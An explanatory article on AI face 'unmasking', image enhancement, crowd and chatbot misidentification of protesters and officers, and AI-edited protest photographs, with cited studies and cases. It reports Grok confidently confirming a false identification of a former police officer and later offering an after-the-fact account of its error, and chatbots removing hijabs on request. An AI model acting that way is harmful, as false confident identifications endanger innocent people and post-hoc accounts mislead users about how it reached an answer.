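Four months earlier, an enhanced picture had caused a different kind of confusion after a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. The FBI published surveillance images of a person in a cap and sunglasses, only one of which showed the face from the front. The sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, then posted what it called a "much clearer image of the suspect".

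An AI model had generated the image. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared it with the FBI's picture and found a wristwatch that the original lacked, a meaningless symbol on the cap, a distorted flag on the T-shirt and an extra person in the background. The skin was smooth and waxy. Anyone could check the watch and the flag against the original, and both were wrong, so there was no reason to trust the face.

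Police took a 22-year-old man into custody on 12 September and released his mugshot. Some people compared it with the enhanced picture, saw that the ears and mouth differed, and concluded that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. The enhanced picture was especially persuasive because a sheriff's office had published it. The invented face in Utah gave people a false reason to think a suspect innocent, whereas the one in Minneapolis contributed to accusations against people who had done nothing.

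The targets were a federal officer on duty and a murder suspect, not demonstrators. The method would fail in the same way on a demonstrator, because the model has only the visible pixels and its training photographs, and for most people neither contains the hidden features. A protest can make the task even harder, because faces in a crowd are often small and turned away, and some marchers wear sunglasses as well as a scarf.

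AI tools are still easy to use for this. Young (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* that both chatbots removed hijabs from pictures of women on request. The hair in the resulting pictures is a guess, as is the jaw when AI fills in a masked face.

### Measuring how close the guess comes

After the Minneapolis case, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested how often commercial chatbots produce a face that software can match to the right person. They used photographs of 400 people, half of them women, divided equally between Black, white, East Asian and South Asian faces. They removed the part of each face below the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to restore it. They then compared each result with the original using ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. Grok had no interface for automated image editing, so they tested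 it by hand on only 80 faces.

To interpret the scores, the researchers compared real photographs. Two pictures of the same person, taken in different settings, had an average similarity score of 0.71, while pictures of two different people of the same sex and racial group averaged 0.04. The restored faces fell in between, at 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

These scores may be too high because each restored face had the same pose and lighting as the photograph it was scored against, which makes a match easier. They may also be too low because a real mask, unlike a cropped picture, can reveal the shape of the face under it. Cooper and Farid therefore ran a second test on news photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks during the pandemic. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the covered part and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. ChatGPT's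 faces averaged 0.41 and Gemini's 0.37.

They then set five thresholds, from lenient to strict, and counted how many senators' reconstructed faces failed to match their portraits. They repeated the test with a second network, AdaFace.

| False match rate allowed | Senators missed (ArcFace) | Senators missed (AdaFace) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
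| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 52.3% | 44.5% |

At the same thresholds, the software missed almost none of the pairs of real photographs. The average and spread that Cooper and Farid give for different people imply that the strictest ArcFace threshold is about 0.4. An average reconstructed senator scores roughly the same, so about half of the reconstructions fail at that threshold.

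The result also depends on chance. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT reconstruct the same senator's face 100 times from the same photograph and request, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Some of those faces would pass the strictest threshold, while others would fall far short. Gemini's 100 attempts scored between 0.21 and 0.36, so none would pass. A user who keeps asking until the face "looks right" cannot know which attempt is closest. Running several of the faces through a search tool may bring up a different set of strangers for each.

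### What the senators' test leaves open

Cooper and Farid conclude that AI unmasking is unsuitable for identifying people, and their results support this for searches of the open web. Their test was easier than such a search in one respect, because they compared each reconstruction with a portrait of the right senator, while someone searching the web has to pick the right person out of millions or billions of pictures. At the strictest threshold, the search would miss a portrait of the right person about half the time and would still return tens of thousands of strangers' pictures from a gallery the size of Clearview's. But the gallery might hold many pictures of the right person, which would give the search more chances to find one that scores well.

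Reconstruction is more useful to someone with a short list of candidates. At the most lenient threshold, about 92% of the senators' reconstructed faces matched their portraits. Suppose a hostile group compares a filled-in face with photographs of 50 known activists. If the protester is among them, the software will usually pick out the right photograph. If the protester is not, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 will match by accident, assuming the comparisons are independent. The group could not tell an accidental match from a correct one.

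The chatbots would probably do worse on pictures of protesters than they did in this test. Senators are public figures, and a model may have seen many pictures of them in training, as Cooper and Farid acknowledge. The test photographs also came from news outlets, whose pictures are usually sharper than a frame from a phone video.

The error rates are somewhat uncertain. Cooper and Farid calculated the thresholds by fitting a bell curve to the scores for pairs of different people. If the sexes are evenly spread across the four racial groups, 400 people give only about 9,800 pairs of the same sex and group. Measuring a false match rate of one in a million directly would take about ten million comparisons, according to a rule of thumb that Dai and colleagues cite. The strictest threshold is therefore an extrapolation, and a few pairs of strangers who look unusually alike could shift it.

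They also set the thresholds with real faces and did not measure how often an invented face matches a stranger. Such a match probably hurt the gun shop owner. An invented face might match more strangers than a real one, because models favour common features, or it might match fewer.

The largest gap is that Cooper and Farid did not compare the masked photographs themselves with the portraits, so nobody can tell from their results whether filling in the face made matching better or worse than leaving the mask on. The eyes and forehead alone may have produced most of the similarity. NIST's mask tests showed that some recognition software can match masked faces directly.

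Cooper and Farid reply that such software needs a database of known faces, whereas people turn to AI unmasking when they have no idea who the person is. If DiResta is right, this distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the users in Minneapolis put the invented face straight into a search engine, which is a database of known faces. They could have searched with the masked face instead, and the query would have contained only real features.

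### Why enhancement sometimes improves matching

Results have been more encouraging for blurred faces than for masked ones. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) used two photographs of each of 3,000 people and damaged one of each pair with blur, noise, heavy compression or other faults. They restored the damaged pictures with a diffusion model and tried to match them to the undamaged ones. Restoration raised the success rate from 29.1% to 84.5% overall, and from 4.8% to 90.5% for one kind of blur.

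The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The averages include undamaged photographs, all of which matched before and after. Ugail and colleagues also counted a match only above a score of 0.75, although real pairs of the same person averaged 0.71 in Cooper and Farid's test with the same type of network. If the two scales are comparable, a threshold this strict makes damaged pictures seem harder to match than they are. The success rates for each kind of damage are also all multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests that each comes from 21 trials, not 3,000. Dubai Police funded the work and employ three of its five authors.

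Dos Santos and colleagues found smaller gains on pictures of 90 people from a surveillance collection, which they had shrunk as described above. Software ranked the right person first for 31.1% of the small pictures and for 52.2% after their method had enlarged them. Their method combines several images of the same person, such as consecutive video frames, so it has more real information than a single picture provides. Most of the gain did not depend on this, since two earlier methods reached 46% and 47% using one picture at a time. GFPGAN, another restoration tool, reduced the success rate to 17.8%.

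Enhancement has worked less well on real surveillance footage. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, filmed people with an ordinary indoor security camera and used software to match the faces to good photographs of the same people. Without enhancement, the software identified the right person 62.6% of the time. With four ready-made enhancement tools, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 64.8%; two tools improved it slightly and two reduced it. Retraining the tools on artificially damaged portraits raised the best result to 70.1%. Retraining them on the real security footage brought one tool to 62.75%, about the same as no enhancement, and made the other three far worse, with one falling to 3.2%.

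Even the 70.1% figure may be too high. Das and colleagues describe their training and test sets as containing different people, but they count 223 people in the training set, which is everyone in the collection. They also searched only for people known to be in the gallery.

In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), Norman and Farid found that AI restoration made facial recognition less accurate. They built line-ups of six photographs, one of the person sought and five of that person's closest lookalikes, and the facial recognition system ArcFace chose correctly in 89.5% of them. They then used AI tools to turn the face in every photograph to the front, and in some versions to sharpen it as well. Accuracy fell to between 43.4% and 80.4%, depending on the method. The results often looked better to a human viewer, but one tool had blurred away skin texture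 and another had warped some of the faces, altering the small details that distinguish a person from a lookalike.

The same tools helped a little when Norman and Farid used them selectively. They trained a second program to predict which line-ups ArcFace would get wrong and applied the tools only to those, which raised accuracy to 92.8%. Restoration corrected only 221 of the 3,178 failures that the program correctly predicted.

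Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the quality of the pictures they started with. Ugail and colleagues used pictures so badly damaged that most could not be matched correctly, so restoration had few correct matches to lose. Most of Norman and Farid's pictures already matched correctly, and changing them put those matches at risk. The type of damage also matters. A model trained to undo one kind of artificial blur does well on that blur, but security footage mixes poor focus, movement, shadow and awkward angles in ways the model was not trained on.

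A masked face is harder to reconstruct than a blurred one because the camera records almost nothing of what is behind an opaque mask. A blur mixes neighbouring pixels but leaves traces of the mouth and nose that a good model can use, and several frames of video leave more. With a mask, a better model would only produce a more convincing guess. Cooper and Farid likewise attribute the difficulty to "the nature of the problem" and not to the power of today's models. Better enhancement could therefore make it easier to identify a demonstrator filmed from far away for half a minute, but it would make little difference to one who kept a mask on for the whole march, although a search tool could still match the eyes and forehead.

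Clearview already offers such tools along with its face search. Norman and Farid recommend that investigators record which model altered a picture, with what settings and at what stage, so that courts can find out. A defendant who receives only the altered picture cannot tell which features the software added.

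## How the wrong person gets named

People can misidentify a demonstrator without altering a picture or running a face search. Someone posts an unclear photograph, others look for someone who resembles the person in it, and an account with many followers repeats their best guess as fact. Anyone who then looks up the name or asks a chatbot about it may find only the accusation. Corrections come later, and some of the accounts that spread the claim never take it down.

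### Finding a lookalike

On 3 June 2020 a 23-year-old Londoner wore a red, white and blue anorak to an anti-racism march. BBC News' *The peaceful protester falsely accused of burning the union jack* calls him Momo to protect him from further abuse. On 7 June, at another protest, someone in an anorak in the same colours climbed onto the Cenotaph, the war memorial in Whitehall, and seemed to try to burn a union jack. On 8 June Momo posted a photograph of himself at the earlier march. Other people soon shared it, some with his real name, claiming he was the flag-burner.

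Momo and the climber had different faces, builds and coat patterns. News reports had identified the climber as a woman, and police arrested a 20-year-old woman on suspicion of criminal damage. She and Momo are both black. Momo concluded that his accusers cared less about finding the culprit than about having a black person to abuse.

After the Charlottesville march in 2017, people searched much harder and still named the wrong man. A photograph of the torch-lit march on a Friday night showed a bearded man in an "Arkansas Engineering" T-shirt. The Washington Examiner's *Arkansas professor in hiding after Twitter misidentifies him as a white nationalist* reported that thousands of Twitter users spent the night comparing this poor-quality picture with the University of Arkansas' faculty pages. By Saturday they had settled on Kyle Quinn, an assistant professor of biomedical engineering who also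 had a beard. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Case of mistaken ID to be UA lesson* reported that some posts put his university portrait beside the rally picture. According to The Independent's *Charlottesville*, Quinn had spent the evening of the march at an art museum in Bentonville, Arkansas, with his wife and a colleague.

The T-shirt did point to the right university. In WRAL's *U Of A Confirms Man Wearing Engineering T-Shirt In Charlottesville Rally*, the university confirmed that the marcher had been a graduate engineering student there from 2010 to 2013. He would not have been on the faculty pages, so the crowd was choosing the closest lookalike from a list that did not include him. Face search does the same when the protester is missing from the gallery. Other users also misidentified the marcher, naming him as the white nationalist leader Billy Roper (UALR Public Radio, 2017).

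In other cases people have the right name but attach the wrong face to it. After Renee Good's death in January 2026, users passed off photos of two other women as her. Goldin (2026), in *FACT FOCUS*, traced one set to Renee Paquette, a former professional wrestler who shares Good's first name. The other woman had won an honourable mention in a 2020 student poetry competition, and a university's Facebook post about the prizes showed her photo first and Good's third. Someone had probably searched for Good, found the post and copied the wrong photo.

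The pictures misidentified as Alex Pretti, the nurse whom federal agents shot in Minneapolis later that month, are harder to explain as accidents. Supporters of the immigration agents shared photographs of people in dresses or make-up and said they showed Pretti, often with abuse aimed at gay and transgender people. AFP's *Misidentification sparks anti-LGBTQ rhetoric around shooting of Minnesota nurse* (2026) found that the pictures showed four different people. Two showed Kyle Wagner, a Minnesota activist who described himself as a member of Antifa. One Facebook post put these two beside a real photograph of Pretti, as if all three showed the same man, and claimed that a "Radical Left Activist" had fired a gun in a deadly clash.

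A photographer confirmed that he took one of the pictures and that it showed Wagner. Another picture, of a man in a pink dress on a staircase, was a fake that had been on X since November 2024 and had nothing to do with Minneapolis. One post that used it got tens of thousands of likes. Nobody has established who first claimed that these pictures showed Pretti or whether that person believed it. People may have shared them simply because the pictures matched their existing opinion of him.

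### Why repetition looks like proof

The Twitter account that spread Momo's picture most widely was not especially large, but thousands of people retweeted its post or commented on it. Others copied the picture to Facebook and Reddit, and one Facebook post was shared 1,500 times before the company removed it. In The Hill's *Professor wrongly identified as Charlottesville marcher*, Quinn complained of "celebrities and hundreds of people doing no research online". Professional journalists make the same mistake. Full Fact's *Woman falsely linked to viral video involving the PM* (2025) describes how Abby Raworth, who runs a talent agency for hairdressers, was misidentified as a woman filmed with the British prime minister. She complained that well-known journalists had written about her for "massive audiences" without checking.

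Someone who sees the same name in fifty posts may feel that fifty people have confirmed it. How much a confirmation is worth depends on how often its source would also confirm a wrong name:

odds after = odds before × (chance of confirming a right name ÷ chance of confirming a wrong name)

Suppose a first guess at someone's name has a one in ten chance of being right, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a colleague of the accused would confirm a right name nine times in ten but a wrong one only one time in ten, the colleague's confirmation multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. An account that repeats whatever is popular would repeat a wrong name as readily as a right one, so fifty such posts alone would leave the odds at 1 to 9.

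These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If it drew its answer from the posts a user is trying to check, a matching answer is not further evidence that they are correct.

### What Grok added to the case of Christi Hill

Few cases show a chatbot's part in a false accusation as clearly as that of Christi Hill, though she is a former police officer and not a demonstrator. In December 2025 Vickrum Digwa fatally stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, in Southampton. Digwa told the police that he was the victim of a racist attack, and officers handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying. After a judge jailed Digwa for life on 1 June 2026, video from the officers' body cameras caused widespread anger, and people gathered to protest outside the city's police station. Many wanted to know who the officers were, but Hampshire police did not name them.

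Online posts wrongly named Hill and a former colleague. *Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for safety'* (Devlin, Nguyen and Rhoden-Paul) reports that Hill had left the force in April 2024, more than a year before the killing, and that her colleague was abroad when it happened. Their picture came from publicity for a police bravery award, which the force had posted years earlier. *Police officers in hiding and false images* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) found that some posts naming the wrong officers had passed a million views and that claims about Hill had spread in several languages, including German.

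Hill noticed the first posts at about 3am on Tuesday 2 June. She told Full Fact, in *'It escalated to a quite horrendous point'*, that she saw one or two unpleasant comments and was not very worried. Four or five hours later, thousands of people were accusing her. The same day, Grok's replies to users identified Hill and her colleague as the officers in the video. By Thursday, when Grok's output stated that it had "incorrectly named" her because of a "mistake in visual identification", the police had moved her to a safe house.

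The accusation probably did not start with Grok. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that Grok told users who asked that Hill had been there, which suggests that they already had her name. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that Grok relies on public X posts for some of its real-time answers, so it may have been repeating the rumour to users who were trying to check it.

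Grok's own explanation was different: it said it had compared faces and picked the wrong one. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of a mistake without any record of how it made it. Nobody has published a timeline comparing the first posts with Grok's first replies, or counted how many people believed the accusation because Grok confirmed it. Hill thinks the effect was large and says Grok's answers were "fuelling the fire". She may well be right, since many people were using Grok as a fact-checker and a confident yes would have removed their doubts.

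Relying on Grok in this way is common, and Elon Musk, who owns X, encourages it. RTÉ found that daily mentions of Grok averaged 1.27 million before the 2026 war with Iran and rose to 1.8 million on the war's first day. A few days later, Musk told users to "fact check and ask questions about any post" with it. People also ask Grok about protests. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted about the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, users asked it whether his pictures were authentic.

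Grok's record on fact-checking is mixed. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Grok can cite fact-checks only after they are published, and in the first hours of a rumour, when most people ask, it may find only the rumour itself.

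### Has AI misnamed a demonstrator?

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a face search or chatbot giving a demonstrator the wrong name. Hill was a former officer, and the two men called Steve Grove whom users blamed for Good's death had nothing to do with any protest. The nearest case may be a mistaken arrest. Raw Story's *'Y'all are just incompetent'* (2026) reports that federal agents looking for Nekima Levy Armstrong, who had led a protest in a church, tackled and detained Satara Strong-Allen, another black woman, who is about six inches shorter. No known evidence connects that mistake with face recognition.

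A Pennsylvania woman who attended the pro-Trump rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 said that the Department of Homeland Security had interrogated her, the FBI had visited her, and she and her daughter had faced repeated searches before flights. Mind Matters' *False Identification* (2021) attributes this treatment to a face recognition error, but it relies on her own account, and officials did not respond to questions.

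Few failed searches become public, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about how often such errors happen. People who get an angry message or a visit from an agent may never learn that their name came from a machine.

### Corrections

Dozens of people pointed out that Momo was not the person on the Cenotaph, but many accounts left their posts up, and Twitter said that the most widely shared one did not break its rules. Quinn's university cleared his name after confirming who the marcher was. Hill got a correction from Grok within two days but said it was not "good enough for the chaos".

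Hill's former employer, Hampshire police, was best placed to clear her. The force said that people were sharing names that were "simply not true", but Hill complained that it had not publicly confirmed that she no longer worked there. The Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, told Full Fact that neither she nor her colleague had been involved. The force may have stayed silent because clearing officers one at a time would help people work out who had been there. But confirming that Hill had left the force would have revealed very little.

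None of these accounts reports how many people saw a correction. Corrections probably reached fewer people than the accusations did, because people who had already read the claim had no reason to look again.

### How the Sedition Hunters worked

The volunteers who searched for the Capitol rioters faced the same difficulties on a much larger scale. In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) collected 321,662 English-language tweets that 65,282 users had posted with the group's hashtag over a year. Fewer than 8% contained anything new, and the rest were retweets. A few accounts did much of the gathering, sorting and distributing of evidence.

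Members of the Sedition Hunters community gave each unknown rioter a nickname based on clothing or behaviour, such as "#RackFighter", instead of starting with a name, and collected every picture of that person under it. *Sedition Hunters* (Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2021) describes how members then combined the clearest shots into one composite image and recorded their findings in shared spreadsheets. An arrest warrant cited some of these composites and used one suspect's nickname 13 times.

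Some members of the group built face-matching databases from the riot footage, so that a picture of an unknown man could lead to other pictures of him from the same day. A wrong match in such a database adds a stranger's picture to a file. Someone may notice the error, and the match alone does not name anyone. According to the Renew Democracy Initiative, the group also used PimEyes, a public face search site, which can lead to a name. The Initiative describes the group as defending democracy but says that such power in the hands of online vigilantes "should raise eyebrows".

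The group made mistakes, especially early on. One suspect wore a hat with the letters "CFD", and people mistook him for a retired member of the Chicago Fire Department who looked similar. Much as in Quinn's case, a piece of clothing suggested an institution, and the crowd found a lookalike there. Tweets naming the firefighter were still online when Venkatagiri and colleagues wrote their paper, including one from an account with more than 26,000 followers. In another case, AI enhancement left marks on a picture, and people wrongly concluded from them that a suspect had taped over the logo on his hat.

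After a string of such errors, several prominent accounts told their followers not to name anyone in public and to send names to the FBI instead. The person who ran the main account had given similar advice within two weeks of the riot, telling the Los Angeles Times (*On social media, amateur digital sleuths*, 2021) that "online witch hunts can be bad or dangerous". Most of the traffic was retweets, so a rule followed by the leading accounts would have shaped much of what others shared. Not everyone followed it. KALW (2022) interviewed Mary, a volunteer who opposed mass incarceration and whose group did not report its findings to the FBI. Her group also investigated every member of the Oath Keepers militia who had turned up, whether or not they had committed a crime.

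When someone sends a wrong name to the police, investigators are supposed to catch the error. Washington's police received about 17,000 tips within a day of publishing photographs of suspects, and said they would verify a person's involvement before making an arrest. An FBI spokeswoman told NPR (2021) that agents were working to verify tips from the public. In one Capitol case described by The Washington Times (2021), investigators had a face recognition match, and their affidavit also quotes the suspect's own account of seeing a police officer knocked down by a barricade.

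This arrangement depends on the police doing that work. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating face search results as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). An innocent person whose name goes to the FBI may still get a visit from an agent, but strangers do not learn the name, and one investigator can close the matter.

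It is unknown how often the volunteers were wrong. The court cases that cite them are a sample selected for success, and neither study of the group includes a count of wrong names. Research on other crowds adds little. Yu and colleagues mention four people whom internet users misidentified after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, but an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of names proposed. There seems to be no published figure for how often crowds' identifications of demonstrators are wrong.

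### Checks that lower the risk

In most of these cases, one fact about the accused person's life would have shown that the identification was wrong. Momo's photograph came from a march four days before the flag incident, Quinn was in another state, and Hill had left the police. Such facts are stronger evidence than a resemblance because they do not depend on the picture. The accusers could have asked the people they named before publishing. A journalist did message Momo to ask whether he was the person in the video, but others soon named him anyway.

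Differences between two faces are more informative than similarities, but people who want a match tend to look for similarities. A shared beard proves little because so many men have one, while a permanent feature that only one of the men has can rule out a match. AFP noted that Wagner's tattoos did not appear in any available picture of Pretti. When users claimed that a man with a Nazi tattoo on his neck was the officer who had shot Good, Goldin compared the two and found that the officer had no such tattoo and a differently shaped earlobe. Care is still needed when software suggests the match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that how well people spot a false match depends on the face recognition algorithm and how strictly it is set.

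Finding the earliest copy of a picture can show who is in it. AFP exposed the staircase picture this way, and the same search would have traced Hill's photograph back to the bravery award. It helps less when the picture is new and the person in it is unknown, as at Charlottesville.

The Sedition Hunters' most useful rule was to keep a suspected name private until someone had tested it. Someone who guesses wrong in private can withdraw the name before strangers act on it. John Scott-Railton, a University of Toronto researcher who led one of the early searches, told followers with a guess to send a private message, fill in a tip form or email a reporter. *SleuthTalk* (2026) applies a similar idea to historical photographs, with private workspaces where people can discuss who is in a picture.

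The rule is harder to follow for people who distrust the police or are trying to identify a police officer. Reporters can help in these cases, if they check the identification. Someone who wants Pretti to be the man in the pink dress has no reason to make any of these checks.

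## Altering a real photograph of a protester

A protester can be named correctly and still be misrepresented. Someone can change one detail in a real photograph, such as the person's expression or the words on their placard, while leaving the face recognisable and the street unchanged.

The unaltered parts of the picture make the change believable. A sceptical viewer who checks the place, date, clothes and bystanders will find them all correct, but they would be correct whether or not someone had altered the expression, so these checks are no evidence that it is real. Errors can appear only in the small altered area, whereas a fully generated scene has hundreds of details that could go wrong, and a single garbled street sign may expose the fake.

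Finding the original photograph is the surest way to expose such an edit, but fact-checkers cannot always do so. Lead Stories (2025) examined a picture of a London rally with placards that seemed to welcome rapists. The inscription on a statue in the background showed that the location was Whitehall, where the group Stand Up to Racism had held a rally on 1 February 2025 with signs reading "Refugees Welcome". Lead Stories did not find the original photograph, so it relied on forensic software and the organisers' pictures of their signs.

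### What the edits imply

Editing a protester's facial expression changes what they appear to feel. Added tears suggest weakness or remorse, and an added smile suggests that the grievance is not serious.

Changing the words on a placard changes what the protester appears to believe. In October 2015 a journalist photographed a woman at a rally for Syrian refugees in Saskatoon, Canada. She wore an Amnesty International sign saying that her door was open for refugees. Full Fact explains that someone changed "door" to "legs", which turned an offer of shelter into a sexual insult. The British politician Nigel Farage tweeted the altered image and later deleted it. In July 2023 the image circulated again as a comment on the riots in France, although the woman had been demonstrating in Canada. One Twitter user, quoted by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, wrote that she had helped to weaken "a great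 nation".

Replacing an object in the photograph changes what the protester appears to have done. Swapping the face keeps the real act and placard but attributes them to someone else. Darkening the protester's skin doesn't attribute any new belief or act to them, and it discredits them only among viewers who already think worse of people with darker skin.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

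On 18 January 2026 demonstrators interrupted a Sunday service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors was also a senior ICE official. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, helped lead them. Federal agents arrested her and two others on 22 January. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph showing Levy Armstrong in handcuffs, with a neutral expression, as an officer led her away.

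About half an hour later, the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" who had orchestrated "church riots". Vice President JD Vance shared the post, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears* notes that the post did not disclose the change. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* calls the image highly realistic and says that only a comparison with the earlier version revealed the edit. That comparison was easy because a member of the same government had just published the original on the same site. Many people replied that the image looked manipulated. X also attached a Community Note, a correction written by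 users, describing the picture as "digitally altered", according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026).

The New York Times ran both pictures through a commercial detector, which classified Noem's version as real and found signs of manipulation in the other. Its reporters then asked Gemini and Grok to alter Noem's photograph and got images nearly identical to the other version, according to the digital rights group EFF. Hany Farid, who helped test AI unmasking, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI, though it was unclear how. Tests for Google's invisible watermark gave inconsistent results.

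Levy Armstrong's skin also looks darker in the White House version. EFF argues that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin is to play on racial prejudice, and recalls the anger in 1994 when *Time* magazine put a darkened photograph of O.J. Simpson on its cover. But a generative model that adds tears may also redraw the whole face and change its colour, even if nobody asked for that. The instructions behind the edit are not public, so the darkening is weak evidence of intent. The White House still published the darkened image, and its staff had the original to compare it with. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, Levy Armstrong said "They needed to manufacture an image of me broken" and likened the result to the caricatures of black people from the eras of slavery and segregation.

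On 23 January Levy Armstrong released a video of her arrest that her husband, Marques Armstrong, shot. Brook and Raza (2026) report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that the video, which lasts more than seven minutes, shows agents handcuffing her and leading her into a vehicle, and that she never appears to cry. When she asked why one of the agents was also filming, the agent replied, "It's not going to be on Twitter", and added that they did not want to create a false narrative.

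Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest, so EFF goes slightly too far in suggesting that without Noem's post the public might never have known what it really looked like. But with only the video, people could have claimed that Levy Armstrong broke down at a moment it missed. Noem's photograph ruled this out because it showed the same instant as the altered image, from the same angle.

Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, replied to critics on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the account often posts memes to communicate its message, but that the pictures of detained immigrants President Trump had shown reporters that week were not digitally altered. The White House was thus presenting some pictures of detainees as authentic and others as memes, but it had not labeled the altered one.

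### The photograph and the court case

Lawyers disagreed about how much the picture would matter at a trial. Jordan Kushner, who represents Levy Armstrong, told CBS News that the White House was prejudicing potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, thought the picture could conceivably do so. He told The Intercept (*White House Doctored Photo With AI*) that Levy Armstrong looks weak and scared in it, which some people may interpret as guilt. He would use the picture to argue that the prosecution was political, because the White House controls the attorney general. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, expected neither a dismissal nor any meaningful penalty. He thought the outrage was that officials had turned "a simple disorderly conduct case" into a federal prosecution. Legal experts whom Martucci interviewed for *Experts* thought the post might have damaged the government's own case.

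These lawyers were discussing two separate arguments. The first is that the picture biased jurors. That depends on how many of them saw and believed it, which a judge can ask them. The second is that the government brought the charges out of hostility. The post is at best indirect evidence of that, since press staff, not prosecutors, published it.

Within two weeks, Kushner cited the picture in a filing that asked the court to lift Levy Armstrong's conditions. She needed permission to travel to other states and could not have a gun in her home, while co-defendants released on 30 January faced no such restrictions. In the filing, quoted at length in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, he listed the altered photograph, "making her face darker", among the signs of the government's bad faith. The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite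 Them in Court* reports that he also cited the attorney general's posting of 16 other protesters' names and mugshots.

In June the St Paul city attorney declined to bring charges over the protest, according to Biblical Recorder's *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters* (2026). The federal case has meanwhile grown to 38 defendants, all of whom have pleaded not guilty. They include journalists who covered the protest, and two of them, Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, are among those asking the court to dismiss the case, according to Hoggard's *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest* (2026).

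The court scheduled four days of hearings in early November for more than 60 motions. One alleges selective or vindictive prosecution under the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which Congress passed in 1994 after violent protests at abortion clinics (MPR News, *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges*, 2026). Prosecutors dispute that the charges are political (Combs, *Cities Church Protest*, 2026).

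On 10 November Levy Armstrong's lawyer argued that the indictment also misrepresents her words. Prosecutors treat a remark about judgment as a threat. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that the pastor who says he heard it told the grand jury he recognised it as a quotation from the Bible. Levy Armstrong denies making the remark. No judge appears to have ruled on whether the photograph damaged her chance of a fair trial, so Kuby's prediction has held so far.

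### A smile, a torn document and a borrowed placard

In May 2023 police in Delhi detained several of India's best-known wrestlers as they marched towards the new parliament building. The wrestlers wanted the authorities to arrest the head of the national wrestling federation, whom female athletes had accused of sexual harassment, which he denied. A selfie taken in a police vehicle showed Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat with serious faces. In the version that spread online both were smiling, and people who shared it took this as proof that the protest was a stunt. Fact-checkers got similar smiles by putting the original through FaceApp, a face-editing phone app.

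An edited expression does most harm when it contradicts the protester's own account, as the edits to the photographs of Levy Armstrong and the wrestlers were meant to do. Levy Armstrong had presented herself as unbowed, so the White House added tears to show her in despair. The wrestlers said that powerful men had wronged them, and the fake added smiles that made them appear to be enjoying the day.

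The fake of Emma González, now known as X González, dates from March 2018 and did not require generative AI. González had survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a month earlier and had become a prominent campaigner for gun control. *Teen Vogue* filmed González tearing a paper shooting target in half. Someone replaced the target with the US Constitution, and the result spread as a still and a short animation around the time of the March for Our Lives, a national demonstration against gun violence. The change turned a political statement about guns into one about the country's founding law, and seemed to confirm what opponents said gun control campaigners wanted.

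The edit to the London photograph replaced the demonstrator holding the "Refugees welcome here" placard with the blonde woman from the French video, who had been trying to stop people from looting a Paris supermarket. The original demonstrator, photographed in 2016, was a black woman, according to Facta's Italian fact-check *No, la donna che si è opposta ai saccheggiatori in Francia* (2026). Lead Stories found an invisible watermark from an AI tool in the half of the composite with the placard. Facta says the intended joke was that the blonde woman had campaigned for migrants, and now they were robbing the shop she was defending.

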